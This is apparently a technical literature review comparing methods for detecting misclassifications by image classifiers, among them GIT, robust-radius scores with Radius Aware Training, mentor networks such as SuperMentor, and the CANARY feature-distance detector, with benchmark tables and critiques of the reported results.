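| Gradient, no filter | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Gradient, blurred copy | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gradient, blur and median | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Neither the blur nor the gradient alone beat the ensemble, but the two together did on every kind of image. Here the gradient clearly added information that the output for the blurred copy lacked. Adding a second filter had mixed effects, and on clean images and shot noise the blur worked better without it.

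Unlike in classification, training on clean images was enough to improve the results on noise. Each street scene yields many candidate boxes, a large share of them wrong, so the detector had far more errors to learn from. This fits the idea that the clean CIFAR-10 set was too small. The best method still lost almost half of its precision under Gaussian noise. Part of GIT's gain may also come from its training on labelled boxes, since the baselines include the network's raw confidence but not a version refitted to those boxes.

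### The missing comparison with softmax confidence

GIT's classification tables don't include MSP, the softmax score of the winning class. Lust and Condurache call this score "a bad measurement for the prediction's uncertainty" and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel. But Hendrycks and Gimpel criticised the score as an estimate of the probability that a prediction is right. They didn't criticise how it ranks predictions, which is all that AUROC measures.

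Results from other studies suggest that MSP would have been hard to beat on clean images. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, propose a score based on the sum of the squared softmax probabilities, and compare it with MSP on pretrained DenseNets. Their MSP results are all higher than GIT's:

| Clean images | MSP in the DOCTOR study | GIT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.872 |
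| CIFAR-100 | 0.869 | 0.796 |
| SVHN | 0.923 | 0.859 |

Kalita and Singh's average for MSP on CIFAR-10, over 14 other networks, was 0.920.

None of these is a matched comparison. The DenseNets in the two studies may have different weights, and GIT's clean test sets were small. In the appendix, the true negative rates (the shares of wrong answers each detector caught) for the clean CIFAR-10 DenseNet test are all multiples of 1/97, which suggests about 100 correctly classified and 100 misclassified images. With so few images, an AUROC of 0.87 has a standard error of almost 0.03. The gap to 0.938 is more than twice that, so the small sample probably doesn't explain it. Training on FGSM doesn't explain it either, because GIT reached only 0.877 when it trained on clean errors. On present evidence, someone who mostly expects clean images has no reason to prefer GIT to MSP.

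On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, however, GIT scores 0.94 to 0.96. This is well above both the logit margin (0.753) and the score from a single blurred copy (0.878) in Kalita and Singh's noise tests, though the networks and noise levels differ. The blur score needs no training, so it would be the right baseline for GIT on noisy images.

### Blur, weather and attackers who know the detector

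All three natural corruptions in GIT's tests are types of noise, and three of its four filters are noise filters. The standard set of 15 corruptions also contains blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Lust and Condurache tested none of these other types, although their first objective requires realistic perturbations.

There are reasons to expect weaker results on them. Smoothing a blurred image can't bring back lost detail, and Kalita and Singh's consistency score did worse than the logit margin on blur. A Wiener filter can in principle undo a blur if the user knows how the optics caused it, but Lust and Condurache tuned only its noise level. None of the three filters removes fog or corrects brightness. The autoencoder might, since it learns what clear images look like, but that too is untested.

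GIT's evaluation is also limited because none of the four attacks was designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about GIT could look for an image whose filtered copies keep the wrong label. Kalita and Singh tried a similar attack on their own score, allowing changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The AUROC for detecting the attack fell from 0.81 to 0.09, but the share of attacks that changed the label also fell, from 98% to 6%. GIT's filters might make such an attack similarly hard, but its published results don't show this.

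Users can add streams for other changes they expect, which Lust and Condurache present as part of the design. For a camera that often tilts, a user might add small rotations. Each new stream requires another forward and backward pass, and the regressions have to learn how much weight to give it. Training on FGSM images may not be enough to learn that weight, because rotating an image does little to cancel a pattern of tiny pixel changes. The user would probably need labelled examples of tilted images, but then the detector would no longer be generalizing to an unseen cause of error.

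## Robust radius: measuring distance to the decision boundary

GIT needs a suitable filter for each cause of error. The robust radius measures the smallest change to the pixels, of any kind, that alters the classifier's label, so no filter has to be chosen. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) treats predictions with a small radius as probable errors and retrains the classifier to make the radius a better guide to errors. In the paper's tests, most of the improvement came from the retraining, and on ImageNet the radius did worse than MSP.

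### The smallest change that alters the label

The robust radius of an image x is

r(x) = min ‖δ‖∞ such that ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x)

Here ŷ is the predicted label, δ is a change to the image, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 means that changing each pixel by at most 0.01 can change the label. The decision boundary consists of the images where the top two classes tie, so the radius is the distance to that boundary.

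The methods for estimating the radius come from research on adversarial attacks, but the detector applies them to ordinary images that nobody has attacked. It alters a copy of each image only to measure a distance, then discards the copy.

A short distance to the decision boundary may indicate an error because the evidence for the label only just outweighed the evidence against it. If a photograph of a dog falls just on the "cat" side of the boundary, a slightly different exposure might have put it on the other side.

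*Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) had already proposed this use of the distance. Its networks for handwritten digits made mistakes mostly on images very close to the boundary, and the nearest rival class tended to be the correct one. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary concluded that distance measures confidence much better than softmax does, because many wrong answers had very high softmax values. As with GIT, those high values don't show that MSP ranks answers badly.

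In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Qin, Wang and colleagues sorted clean test images into ten equal groups by distance to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, accuracy rose with distance. Confidence rose too, but it generally exceeded accuracy most in the groups near the boundary, although the closest images on ImageNet were relatively well calibrated. Distance might therefore correct some of MSP's overconfidence, but they didn't compare images of equal confidence, which would show this more directly.

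### One gradient direction and a binary search

Computing the exact radius of a large network is intractable, so Yan and Weng search along a single direction:

d = sign(∇ₓ L(x, ŷ))

The loss L again uses the predicted class as the label. The sign of its gradient, +1 or −1 for each pixel, gives the direction of the step, as in the FGSM attack. Because the step uses only the sign, it doesn't shrink when the classifier is confident, as GraN's weight gradients do.

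The first estimator, RR-BS, doubles the step along d until the label changes, then narrows the range by binary search. If the label stays the same at a step of 0.004 but changes at 0.008, the next step to try is 0.006. The search takes one backward pass and 25 forward passes. Its result can be larger than the true radius, since the boundary may be closer in another direction.

### The linear estimate

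The second estimator, RR-Fast, replaces the search with a straight-line prediction. Let zᵢ be the logit of class i for the original image, and z′ᵢ the rate at which that logit changes along d. After a step of size t, the logit is about zᵢ + t z′ᵢ. A rival class i ties with the predicted class when

zᵢ + t z′ᵢ = z_ŷ + t z′_ŷ

Solving for t gives

t = (z_ŷ − zᵢ) / (z′ᵢ − z′_ŷ)

This applies only to rivals that are catching up, meaning z′ᵢ is greater than z′_ŷ. The estimated radius is the smallest t among them. The paper's formula reverses the two rates in the denominator, which is presumably a misprint because it would exclude exactly these rivals.

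Suppose an image has the logits 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for fox. Along d, the cat logit falls at a rate of 60 per unit, while dog rises at 40 and fox at 90. The gap between cat and dog is 1 and closes at 100 per unit, so they tie at t = 0.01. The gap between cat and fox is 3 and closes at 150 per unit, so they tie at t = 0.02. The estimated radius is the smaller of the two, 0.01.

The radius is estimated by dividing the gap between two logits by the rate at which the gap shrinks as the pixels change. For the class with the second-highest logit, this gap is the logit margin. If another image has the same logits, with a cat–dog gap of 1, but the gap shrinks by 400 per unit of pixel distance, its radius is at most 0.0025. The two images have the same MSP and logit margin but different radii. The radius is a distance in pixel values, whereas Kalita and Singh's inequality compares the margin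 with how far the logits move.

A related calculation uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's outputs can change anywhere. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the label is guaranteed not to change within a distance equal to the logit margin divided by a multiple of that constant. If every image has the same constant, this distance ranks images exactly as the logit margin does, so it can't detect errors any better. RR-Fast might, because it measures the rate of change separately for each image.

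RR-Fast gets all the rates from one extra forward pass, by taking a step of 0.01 along d and dividing each logit's change by 0.01. This is a long step. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the median radius of correctly classified images was only 0.00089, so the measured rate would be an average over a stretch that runs well past the boundary. Ranking, however, doesn't require exact distances, as these results for a retrained network on CIFAR-10 show:

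| Score | AUROC | AURC × 1000 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.937 | 2.36 | 952 |
| RR-Fast | 0.957 | 1.53 | 825 |
| RR-BS | 0.959 | 1.60 | 60 |
| RR-BS with a multi-step attack | 0.965 | 1.14 | 9 |
| DeepFool | 0.958 | 1.42 | 6 |
| FAB (another precise attack) | 0.963 | 1.27 | 18 |

RR-Fast keeps most of the benefit at almost the speed of MSP. But the MSP baseline here also adjusts the pixels in a pre-processing step, which is tuned on labelled images and normally needs its own backward pass, so plain MSP would probably be faster.

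### Radius Aware Training

In adversarial training, the network learns to classify images that an attack has altered by up to ε per pixel to raise the loss as much as possible. This pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. Yan and Weng tested whether adversarial training also makes errors easier to detect. They also tried training on images altered to lower the loss.

| Training of a ResNet-18 | Median radius, correct answers (× 10⁻⁴) | Median radius, wrong answers (× 10⁻⁴) | AUROC of the radius |
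|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

Adversarial training enlarged the radius of right and wrong answers alike, and the reversed version shrank both. Neither improved the ranking.

Radius Aware Training (RAT) treats correctly and incorrectly classified training images differently. If the network currently classifies an image correctly, RAT alters the image to raise the loss, and training on the altered image pushes the decision boundary away. If the network classifies the image incorrectly, RAT alters it to lower the loss. A mistake near the boundary then becomes correct and has a low loss, so training does less to change the network's answer, while a mistake far from the boundary still has a high loss. RAT adds the loss on the altered images to the ordinary loss and uses ε = 0.001.

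The part of RAT that handles wrong answers needs misclassified training images, but a modern network may make few or no mistakes on its training set, as Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenMix*. This could limit RAT, although its training also uses Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and makes the training set harder to fit.

### DOCTOR, Rel-U and OpenMix

Yan and Weng compare their method with MSP, ODIN and three competitors that rely on softmax probabilities.

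DOCTOR, by Granese and colleagues, computes g = Σ pₖ², the chance that two labels drawn at random from the softmax probabilities would match. A high value of (1 − g)/g suggests an error. The probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) give g = 0.49, and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) give g = 0.375. DOCTOR therefore rates the first prediction as less likely to be wrong, although the second has the larger logit margin.

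In Granese and colleagues' own tests on four image datasets, g improved on MSP's AUROC by at most 0.002. Slightly changing the pixels before computing g added about 0.01 more, but they chose the size of that change using results on the same datasets. DOCTOR changes the pixels by a fixed amount to lower the classifier's certainty. The robust radius instead measures how much the pixels must change before the classifier assigns a new label.

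Rel-U, which Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, gives each pair of classes its own weight:

s(x) = Σᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

The weight dᵢⱼ is large if the classifier splits probability between classes i and j more when it is wrong than when it is right, as it does with cat and dog on CIFAR-10. It is zero when i = j. If all the other weights are 1, the score equals DOCTOR's 1 − g. Learning the weights requires labelled examples of right and wrong predictions.

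OpenMix instead changes how the classifier is trained. Zhu and colleagues blend each training image with an image from outside the known classes, and split the label in the same proportions between the true class and an extra "reject" class. The blends resemble real errors more than the outside images do. At run time, the detector drops the reject class and uses MSP. On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, OpenMix raised AUROC from 0.931 to 0.948 and accuracy from 95.9% to 97.2%.

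Dadalto and colleagues found the opposite on two other networks. With a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, OpenMix raised MSP's FPR95 from 25.8% to 40.4%. They also criticise comparing detectors that run on differently trained classifiers, because such tests can't show which detector is better.

### Results on three datasets

That criticism also applies to the main results for RAT. In the table below, the first four methods use the same ordinarily trained network, while OpenMix and RAT each use their own. The values are AUROC, and "radius" means RR-BS.

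| Method | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.867 | 0.846 | 0.864 |
| ODIN | 0.913 | 0.926 | 0.873 | 0.851 | 0.864 |
| DOCTOR | 0.887 | 0.919 | 0.871 | 0.850 | 0.864 |
| Rel-U | 0.809 | 0.895 | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| OpenMix | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
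| RAT with radius | 0.959 | 0.948 | 0.893 | 0.864 | 0.847 |
| RAT with MSP | 0.937 | 0.941 | 0.894 | 0.869 | 0.868 |

RAT with the radius did best on CIFAR-10. To catch 95% of the WideResNet's errors there, it had to reject 13.7% of the correct answers, compared with 58.7% for MSP on the ordinary network and 12.2% for OpenMix. On CIFAR-100, OpenMix had the better AUROC with both networks. But RAT needs no extra data, while OpenMix needed 300,000 additional images for CIFAR, six times the size of the training set, and 1.8 million for ImageNet.

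RAT lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 95.7% for the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 76.2% to 77.3% on ImageNet. On the other three combinations of model and dataset, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

Rel-U may have done poorly because it had too little data. On CIFAR-10, it had about 1,000 labelled images to learn from. The WideResNet, which is 97.55% accurate, would misclassify about 25 of them, and Rel-U had to learn weights for 45 pairs of classes from those errors. Dadalto and colleagues found that Rel-U generally improves with more labelled data, and in their tests it usually beat MSP.

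### The score alone and the retrained network

For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, Yan and Weng also tested the radius on an ordinarily trained network, so the effect of the score can be separated from that of retraining. Values in brackets are AURC × 1000.

| | Ordinary training | RAT |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.898 (4.43) | 0.937 (2.36) |
| Radius | 0.926 (4.08) | 0.959 (1.60) |

Without retraining, the radius raised AUROC by 0.028 over MSP. It also had a higher AUROC than ODIN but a worse AURC (4.08 compared with 3.48). AURC gives extra weight to errors near the top of the ranking, so the radius probably placed some wrong answers among the most trusted ones.

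Retraining improved both scores more than switching from MSP to the radius did. The paper's headline 29.3% reduction in AURC matches the ResNet-110 results on CIFAR-10, where AURC × 1000 fell from 5.09 to 3.60. The retrained network had a value of 3.77 with MSP, so switching to the radius accounted for only 0.17 of the 1.49 reduction.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from treating right and wrong training images differently. On the WideResNet, plain adversarial training raised the radius's AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955, and the reversed version reached 0.950. This conflicts with the ResNet-18 experiment that motivated RAT, where neither helped. RAT reached 0.959, but its difference from plain adversarial training is within the variation between runs. Those runs differ only in how the test images were split, so they don't include the variation from retraining the network.

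### Where the radius loses to MSP

Using the same retrained network for both scores gives a fairer comparison. The radius then beat MSP by 0.021 and 0.007 on CIFAR-10, but trailed it by 0.001 and 0.006 on CIFAR-100 and by 0.021 on ImageNet. In the paper's ImageNet results, RAT with the radius beats only Rel-U, although Yan and Weng write on their project page that it "consistently outperforms baselines" there.

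One possible reason is that MSP is less misleading near the boundary on ImageNet, as Qin and colleagues found with a different network. Another is that the search follows the gradient, which combines the influence of all 999 rival classes and so may not point towards the nearest boundary. The more precise estimators might do better, but Yan and Weng compared them only on CIFAR-10.

The radius may be more useful when the classifier is very confident. As Yan and Weng raised the minimum softmax probability for including a prediction, AUROC fell for every score, but it fell least for the radius. The radius still can't flag a misclassified image that lies far from the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest that such errors may come from groups that are rare in the training data, such as faces of people from one ethnic group, though they didn't test this.

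## Training a second network to predict the first one's errors

By learning from images the classifier gets wrong, a second network might recognise errors that the robust radius misses. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, call the second network a "mentor" and the classifier a "mentee". On ImageNet, their best mentor, SuperMentor, predicted errors on attacked images better than MSP, but it did no better than MSP on any of four kinds of corrupted image.

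### ConfidNet and the true class's probability

ConfidNet, an earlier method by Corbière and colleagues, trains a small network on the classifier's penultimate features to predict the true class probability (TCP), which is the softmax probability the classifier gives to the correct class. For the toy network, TCP is 0.705 if the photograph shows a cat and 0.260 if it shows a dog, while MSP is 0.705 either way.

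If TCP is above 1/2, the predicted label must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. If TCP is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the predicted label must be wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong.

Nobody knows the true class at run time, so ConfidNet estimates the probability that the classifier gives it, called the true class probability (TCP). ConfidNet passes the classifier's features through five layers that output a number between 0 and 1, and training minimises the squared difference between this number and TCP. Corbière and colleagues then fine-tune a copy of the classifier's earlier layers to predict TCP, leaving the classifier itself unchanged.

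The gains over MSP were small. With VGG-16, a convolutional network, AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100.

ConfidNet has few errors to learn from because it trains on the classifier's own training images. Training it on held-out images instead usually made it worse. For one small network on MNIST, AUPR-Error fell from 57% to 33% because the held-out set was too small to contain more errors than the training set. TCP partly makes up for the shortage, since it also distinguishes a correct answer with a probability of 0.55 from one with 0.99. When Corbière and colleagues replaced TCP with a plain right-or-wrong target, AUPR-Error on CIFAR-10 fell from 49.9% to 48.0%.

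### What the mentor receives and learns

At run time, a mentor receives only the image, not the mentee's features, logits or label. It consists of a ResNet50 or a vision transformer (ViT), pretrained on ImageNet, followed by two small output networks. One imitates the mentee's softmax probabilities, and the other outputs z, the probability that the mentee's label is right.

Each output has its own loss. For z, it is

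L_r = −[c log z + (1 − c) log(1 − z)]

where c is 1 if the mentee's label is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the imitated probabilities, the loss L_d is their KL divergence from the mentee's real ones. The total is

L = αL_r + (1 − α)L_d, with α = (n/N)^q

Here n is the current pass through the training data and N = 30 is the total number of passes. With q = 3, α is only 0.125 halfway through, so training concentrates on imitation first and on errors later. Han and Zhang tuned q for each dataset and used 0.1 for ViT mentors on ImageNet. This puts α at 0.71 on the first pass, so predicting errors dominates from the start.

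Imitation helps for much the same reason as TCP does, because each image then provides more information than just whether the first network classified it correctly. In another version of the paper, leaving out L_d lowered the mentors' average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.9% to 59.3%.

### Gathering enough errors

Han and Zhang train and test mentors on the standard test images (the validation images for ImageNet), not on the mentee's training images. They use 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing, and they keep altered copies of an image on the same side of the split as the original.

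This still gives few errors when the mentee is accurate. The ResNet50 mentee was right on 96.98% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which leaves about 210 errors for training. On ImageNet it was right on 76.13%, which leaves about 8,400. Altering the images produces more errors, and the experiments used three groups:

- Clean images, which Han and Zhang call in-domain.
- Corrupted images, which they call out-of-domain. The corruptions were speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation, all at the mildest standard strength.
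- Attacked images. The attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD), the Carlini–Wagner attack, Jitter, which adds noise to the logits to produce more varied wrong labels, and PIFGSM, which alters patches instead of single pixels. All except Carlini–Wagner could change a pixel by at most 1/255 of its range.

Attacks this mild often fail, and the training sets include both failed and successful ones. As in the tests of GIT, a mentor therefore can't succeed just by recognising attacked images.

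There were nine training sets for each mentee: one clean, four corrupted and four attacked. With three image collections, two mentees (a ResNet50 and a ViT), two mentor architectures and three runs each, there were 324 mentors in total. Each mentor was trained on one set and tested on the test sets corresponding to all nine.

The mentor's score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of the mentee's correct answers that it labels correct and the share of wrong answers that it labels wrong. Random guessing scores 50%, and so does labelling every answer correct.

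### Attacked images made the best training data

Mentors trained on attacked images had the highest average score across the nine tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. PIFGSM was the most useful attack. Training on corrupted images was sometimes slightly better than training on clean ones, and training on all three groups together was marginally better than training on attacked images alone.

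ViT mentors outperformed ResNet50 mentors for both mentees. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, with attacked training images, the ViT mentor scored 74.95% and the ResNet50 mentor scored 63.99%.

Stronger attacks made the training data less useful. A ViT mentor for the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 scored 78.0% when PIFGSM could change pixels by up to 1/255, but only 51.7% when the limit was 8/255. Han and Zhang explain that mildly attacked images lie close to the mentee's decision boundary, so the mentor can learn from them where the boundary is.

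The mix of right and wrong answers in the training data could also explain these results. On clean CIFAR-10 images, only 3% of the mentee's answers are wrong, and the loss gives them no extra weight, so a mentor can do well in training by predicting that nearly every answer is right. A strong attack probably causes the opposite problem, because the mentee gets almost every image wrong. A mild attack gives a more even mix. Training mentors on equal numbers of right and wrong answers would show how much the distance to the boundary matters.

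### SuperMentor and softmax confidence

SuperMentor is a ViT mentor trained on PIFGSM images with changes of up to 1/255. The table gives its balanced accuracy for the ResNet50 mentee on ImageNet, with results averaged over the four corruptions and the four attacks. Trust Score compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. Steep slope loss is another way to train a network to predict whether a classifier's answer is right or wrong.

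| Detector | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperMentor | 78.9% | 75.0% | 78.4% | 77.0% |
| MSP | 77.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% | 74.7% |
| Entropy | 78.0% | 76.3% | 71.8% | 74.5% |
| Trust Score | 70.0% | 70.8% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| Steep slope loss | 66.3% | 69.6% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| ConfidNet | 67.3% | 68.3% | 68.8% | 68.4% |

SuperMentor's overall lead over MSP comes from the four attack tests, out of nine. On the five tests without attacks, MSP averaged 77.3% and SuperMentor 75.8%. SuperMentor was slightly ahead on clean images, tied on spatter and behind on the other three corruptions. ConfidNet did worse than MSP on all nine tests.

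Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, unlike AUROC. Han and Zhang tried MSP thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the table shows the best one, 0.7. These three thresholds were less adequate in a second experiment on images of colorectal tissue, where MSP's average balanced accuracy rose from 53.8% to 63.4% and then 72.1% as the threshold increased. A threshold above 0.9 might have done better still. SuperMentor averaged 81.8% and ConfidNet 76.5%. SuperMentor scored well above MSP on clean tissue images (88.5% to 72.5%) but below it on images with speckle noise (64.1% to 78.5%).

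SuperMentor scored lower on images that differed more from its training data, getting about 70% on ImageNet pictures with swapped backgrounds and about 60% on sketches and artworks.

### Hard images or faults of one network

Some images are hard for any network, for example because they are blurred or show several objects. Other errors come from a fault in one particular network. A mentor that has learned only which images are hard should work equally well for a different classifier, so Han and Zhang tested each mentor on the mentee it had not trained on. These are the ImageNet results:

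| Mentor | Mentee it trained on | Average of all training sets, own mentee → other | Trained on PIFGSM, own mentee → other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ResNet50 | 65.6% → 64.4% | 72.3% → 69.3% |
| ResNet50 | ViT | 64.4% → 63.6% | 69.4% → 68.0% |
| ViT | ResNet50 | 74.4% → 71.7% | 77.0% → 72.9% |
| ViT | ViT | 72.0% → 71.3% | 73.3% → 72.1% |

On average, the mentors kept 89% to 97% of their advantage over guessing. Most of what they had learned therefore applied to both classifiers. SuperMentor for the ResNet50 (77.0%) lost about four points, so it had probably also learned something specific to that network.

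The small drops in the table show that what the mentors learned mostly applies to both mentees, but not how many errors the mentees share, so they don't establish Han and Zhang's conclusion that the two make similar errors. A mentor can transfer perfectly even when many errors differ. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 20 of 100 images, and 15 of those images are the same. A mentor that flags exactly these 15 catches 75% of each classifier's errors and raises no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 87.5% for both, although it misses all the errors that only one of them makes.

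The two mentees also learned from the same training images, so they may share faults that come from that data. A classifier trained on different images would be a harder test of transfer.

*From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) compared two ways of estimating which of an object detector's detections were wrong. One used only the detector's outputs, and the other also used its internal features. The estimator with internal features did better in 15 of 16 conditions, which suggests that these features contain information the outputs lack. But they also describe the image, so the gain could come from recognising hard images. Replacing the detector's features with another network's would help to separate the two explanations.

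Han and Zhang also argue that mentors and mentees have different weaknesses, based on maps of the image regions that influenced each network. On a picture of a baseball, the mentee relied on the background, while SuperMentor relied on the stitches. A few such examples can't establish how a mentor would perform against an attack designed to fool both networks.

### Later error predictors

How hard an image is to classify also depends on the list of possible classes. A picture of an American Eskimo dog is easy to label if the alternatives are cars and planes, but harder if they include the Siberian husky. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to predict the errors of vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class.

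ViLU combines image features, features of the predicted class's description, and a weighted average of the features of all the class descriptions. The weights depend on the image, so the average can reflect which classes the image might be confused with. Lafon and colleagues report that ViLU consistently detects errors better than the model's softmax confidence does. They argue that predictors like ConfidNet carry over poorly to vision-language models because they use only the image.

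In ViLU, right-or-wrong targets also worked better than predicting the classifier's loss. ConfidNet had the opposite result with TCP, which is the exponential of the negative loss. One possible reason is that ViLU gives errors extra weight when they are rare. In a batch with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, each error counts log(1 + 90/10) ≈ 2.3 times as much as a right answer.

A mentor network doesn't use the classifier's confidence, so an obvious step is to average its score with the classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP). Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) tried this in *MetaErr*, using a ResNet50 that takes only the image as input to predict the errors of a deliberately weak GoogLeNet. They report that the average beat either score alone.

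Totakura and Chakraborty's figures can't be right, though. The GoogLeNet labelled 64.08% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If a system accepts the most trusted 70% of its answers, at most 64.08/70, or 91.5%, of those can be correct, even with a perfect ranking. They report 91.5% for their predictor alone, which would require a practically perfect ranking, and 92.5% for the average with MSP, which is impossible. Their results for CIFAR-100 and SVHN have the same problem, so the experiment can't show whether combining the two scores helps.

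## CANARY: finding what softmax confidence leaves out

A second score can improve on MSP only if it contains information about errors that MSP lacks. Shin and Kim looked for such information in the penultimate features, without training another network. Their detector, CANARY, almost never did worse than MSP, but its average gain in AUROC was less than one percentage point on each of the five main networks.

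### What a single number can't show

ViT-B/16 represents each image with 768 penultimate-layer features, and MSP reduces them to one number. At any point in this 768-dimensional space, MSP changes fastest along its gradient. A small step in any of the 767 independent directions perpendicular to the gradient leaves MSP almost unchanged.

The toy network has one such direction, its second feature, which doesn't affect the probabilities. If nearly every cat in the training set has a second feature close to 1, a value of 6 suggests that something is wrong, but it doesn't change the MSP.

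The logits may still contain the missing information. In the toy network, for example, the energy score would change. The last layer of ViT-B/16 turns 768 features into 1,000 logits, and Shin and Kim point out that a layer of this shape can preserve every feature. MSP loses the information by keeping only the largest probability.

A useful second score must therefore vary in directions that MSP ignores. That isn't enough, because many of those directions may be unrelated to errors, and finding out which ones matter takes an experiment. The argument holds only for small steps, because the gradient differs from image to image. It also applies to any score that is a single number, including the distance CANARY uses.

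### Which feature distances add to MSP

Shin and Kim broke feature-based scores down into three choices and tested combinations of them on ViT-B/16:

- The basis determines which part of the features to remove before measuring anything. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the features vary most. The part left after removing those directions is the residual.
- The distance measures how unusual the residual is, for example with a Mahalanobis score or by looking at nearby training images.
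- The reference is the group for comparison, either all training images or only those of the predicted class.

When the score was used without MSP, the choice of reference mattered most. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of all classes raised AUROC by 5.6 points, while the choice of basis made a difference of 2.1 points and the choice of distance 1.5. Combining the score with MSP reduced the advantage of using the predicted class to about 0.2 points on every network.

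Shin and Kim call this conditional redundancy. Training pushes the features of different classes apart, and the last layer uses the same differences to compute the logits. An image that falls between the cats and the dogs is therefore far from a typical cat and also has a low MSP. The distance finds many errors, but most of them already have a low MSP. Kalita and Singh found a similar overlap for scores that compare transformed copies.

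The predicted class was still the better reference on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Combining MSP with a comparison to the predicted class improved the ranking on every network. Comparison with all classes helped less, and it worsened the ranking on ViT-B/16.

The best distance depended on the network. On ViT-B/16, the residuals of each class roughly follow a normal distribution, and fitting a separate one to each class gave an AUROC of 0.748 without MSP. Extreme residuals are more common in Swin-B, another vision transformer, and in the convolutional networks. On Swin-B, the separate distributions scored 0.740, while a simpler model with one covariance for all classes scored 0.754. The distance to the 100th nearest training image, which doesn't require residuals to follow a particular distribution, scored 0.747 on ViT-B/16 and 0.760 on Swin-B. On each of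 six networks, it scored at most about 0.006 below the best alternative.

The choice of basis made little difference, with PCA and two kinds of autoencoder scoring within 0.2 points of each other. It is doubtful that any directions need to be removed, although Shin and Kim write that a detector avoids redundancy "only by projecting away the principal subspace". Varying the share of directions removed from 0 to 90% changed the combined score's AUROC by at most 0.0021, and by less than 0.001 on Swin-B, where CANARY gains about 0.008 over MSP. They explain that combining the score with MSP makes the extra directions harmless. If so, the gain must come mostly from comparing an image with its neighbours in the predicted class, and PCA's main benefit is saving memory.

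### From features to a score

CANARY works with any trained classifier and leaves its weights alone. It has five steps:

1. Collect the penultimate features φ of all training images that the classifier labels correctly. Compute their mean μ and their top K principal directions, the columns of a matrix V. For most networks, K is 512.
2. Compute the residual of each image, r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(φ(x) − μ). For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of the 768 dimensions.
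3. For a new image, measure the distance d(x) from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among the stored images of the predicted class.
4. Convert this distance to a percentile, s_r(x) = 1 − F(d(x)), where F(t) is the share of correctly classified validation images with a distance of at most t. An s_r of 0.02 means that only 2% of them are farther away. Convert MSP to a percentile s_m in the same way, so that a low value means unusually low confidence.
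5. Combine the two:

S(x) = w ln s_m(x) + (1 − w) ln s_r(x)

The weight w is the only number tuned for each network. Shin and Kim chose it on half of the clean validation images, checked it on the other half, and repeated this with five random seeds. The detector therefore needs clean labelled images, but no corrupted or OOD ones.

Suppose the classifier labels three photographs, A, B and C, as "cat". A and B have the same confidence, but B shows a dog, and its features are unusual for a cat. C has lower confidence and features typical of a cat.

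| Photograph | s_m | s_r | S with w = 0.95 | S with w = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.91 | −0.85 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.02 | −1.07 | −1.82 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | −1.17 | −1.00 |

MSP can't separate A from B, but CANARY ranks A higher with either weight. B still ranks above C with w = 0.95, the value for ViT-B/16, but drops to last place with w = 0.70, the value for the convolutional network EfficientNet-B4.

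### Why the way of combining matters

Adding a distance to MSP can make error detection much worse. Gogulapati used logistic regression to combine MSP, entropy and a simpler distance, measured from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC fell from 0.923 for MSP alone to 0.881. The 5,000 most trusted answers included 34 errors with the combined score, versus 8 with entropy alone.

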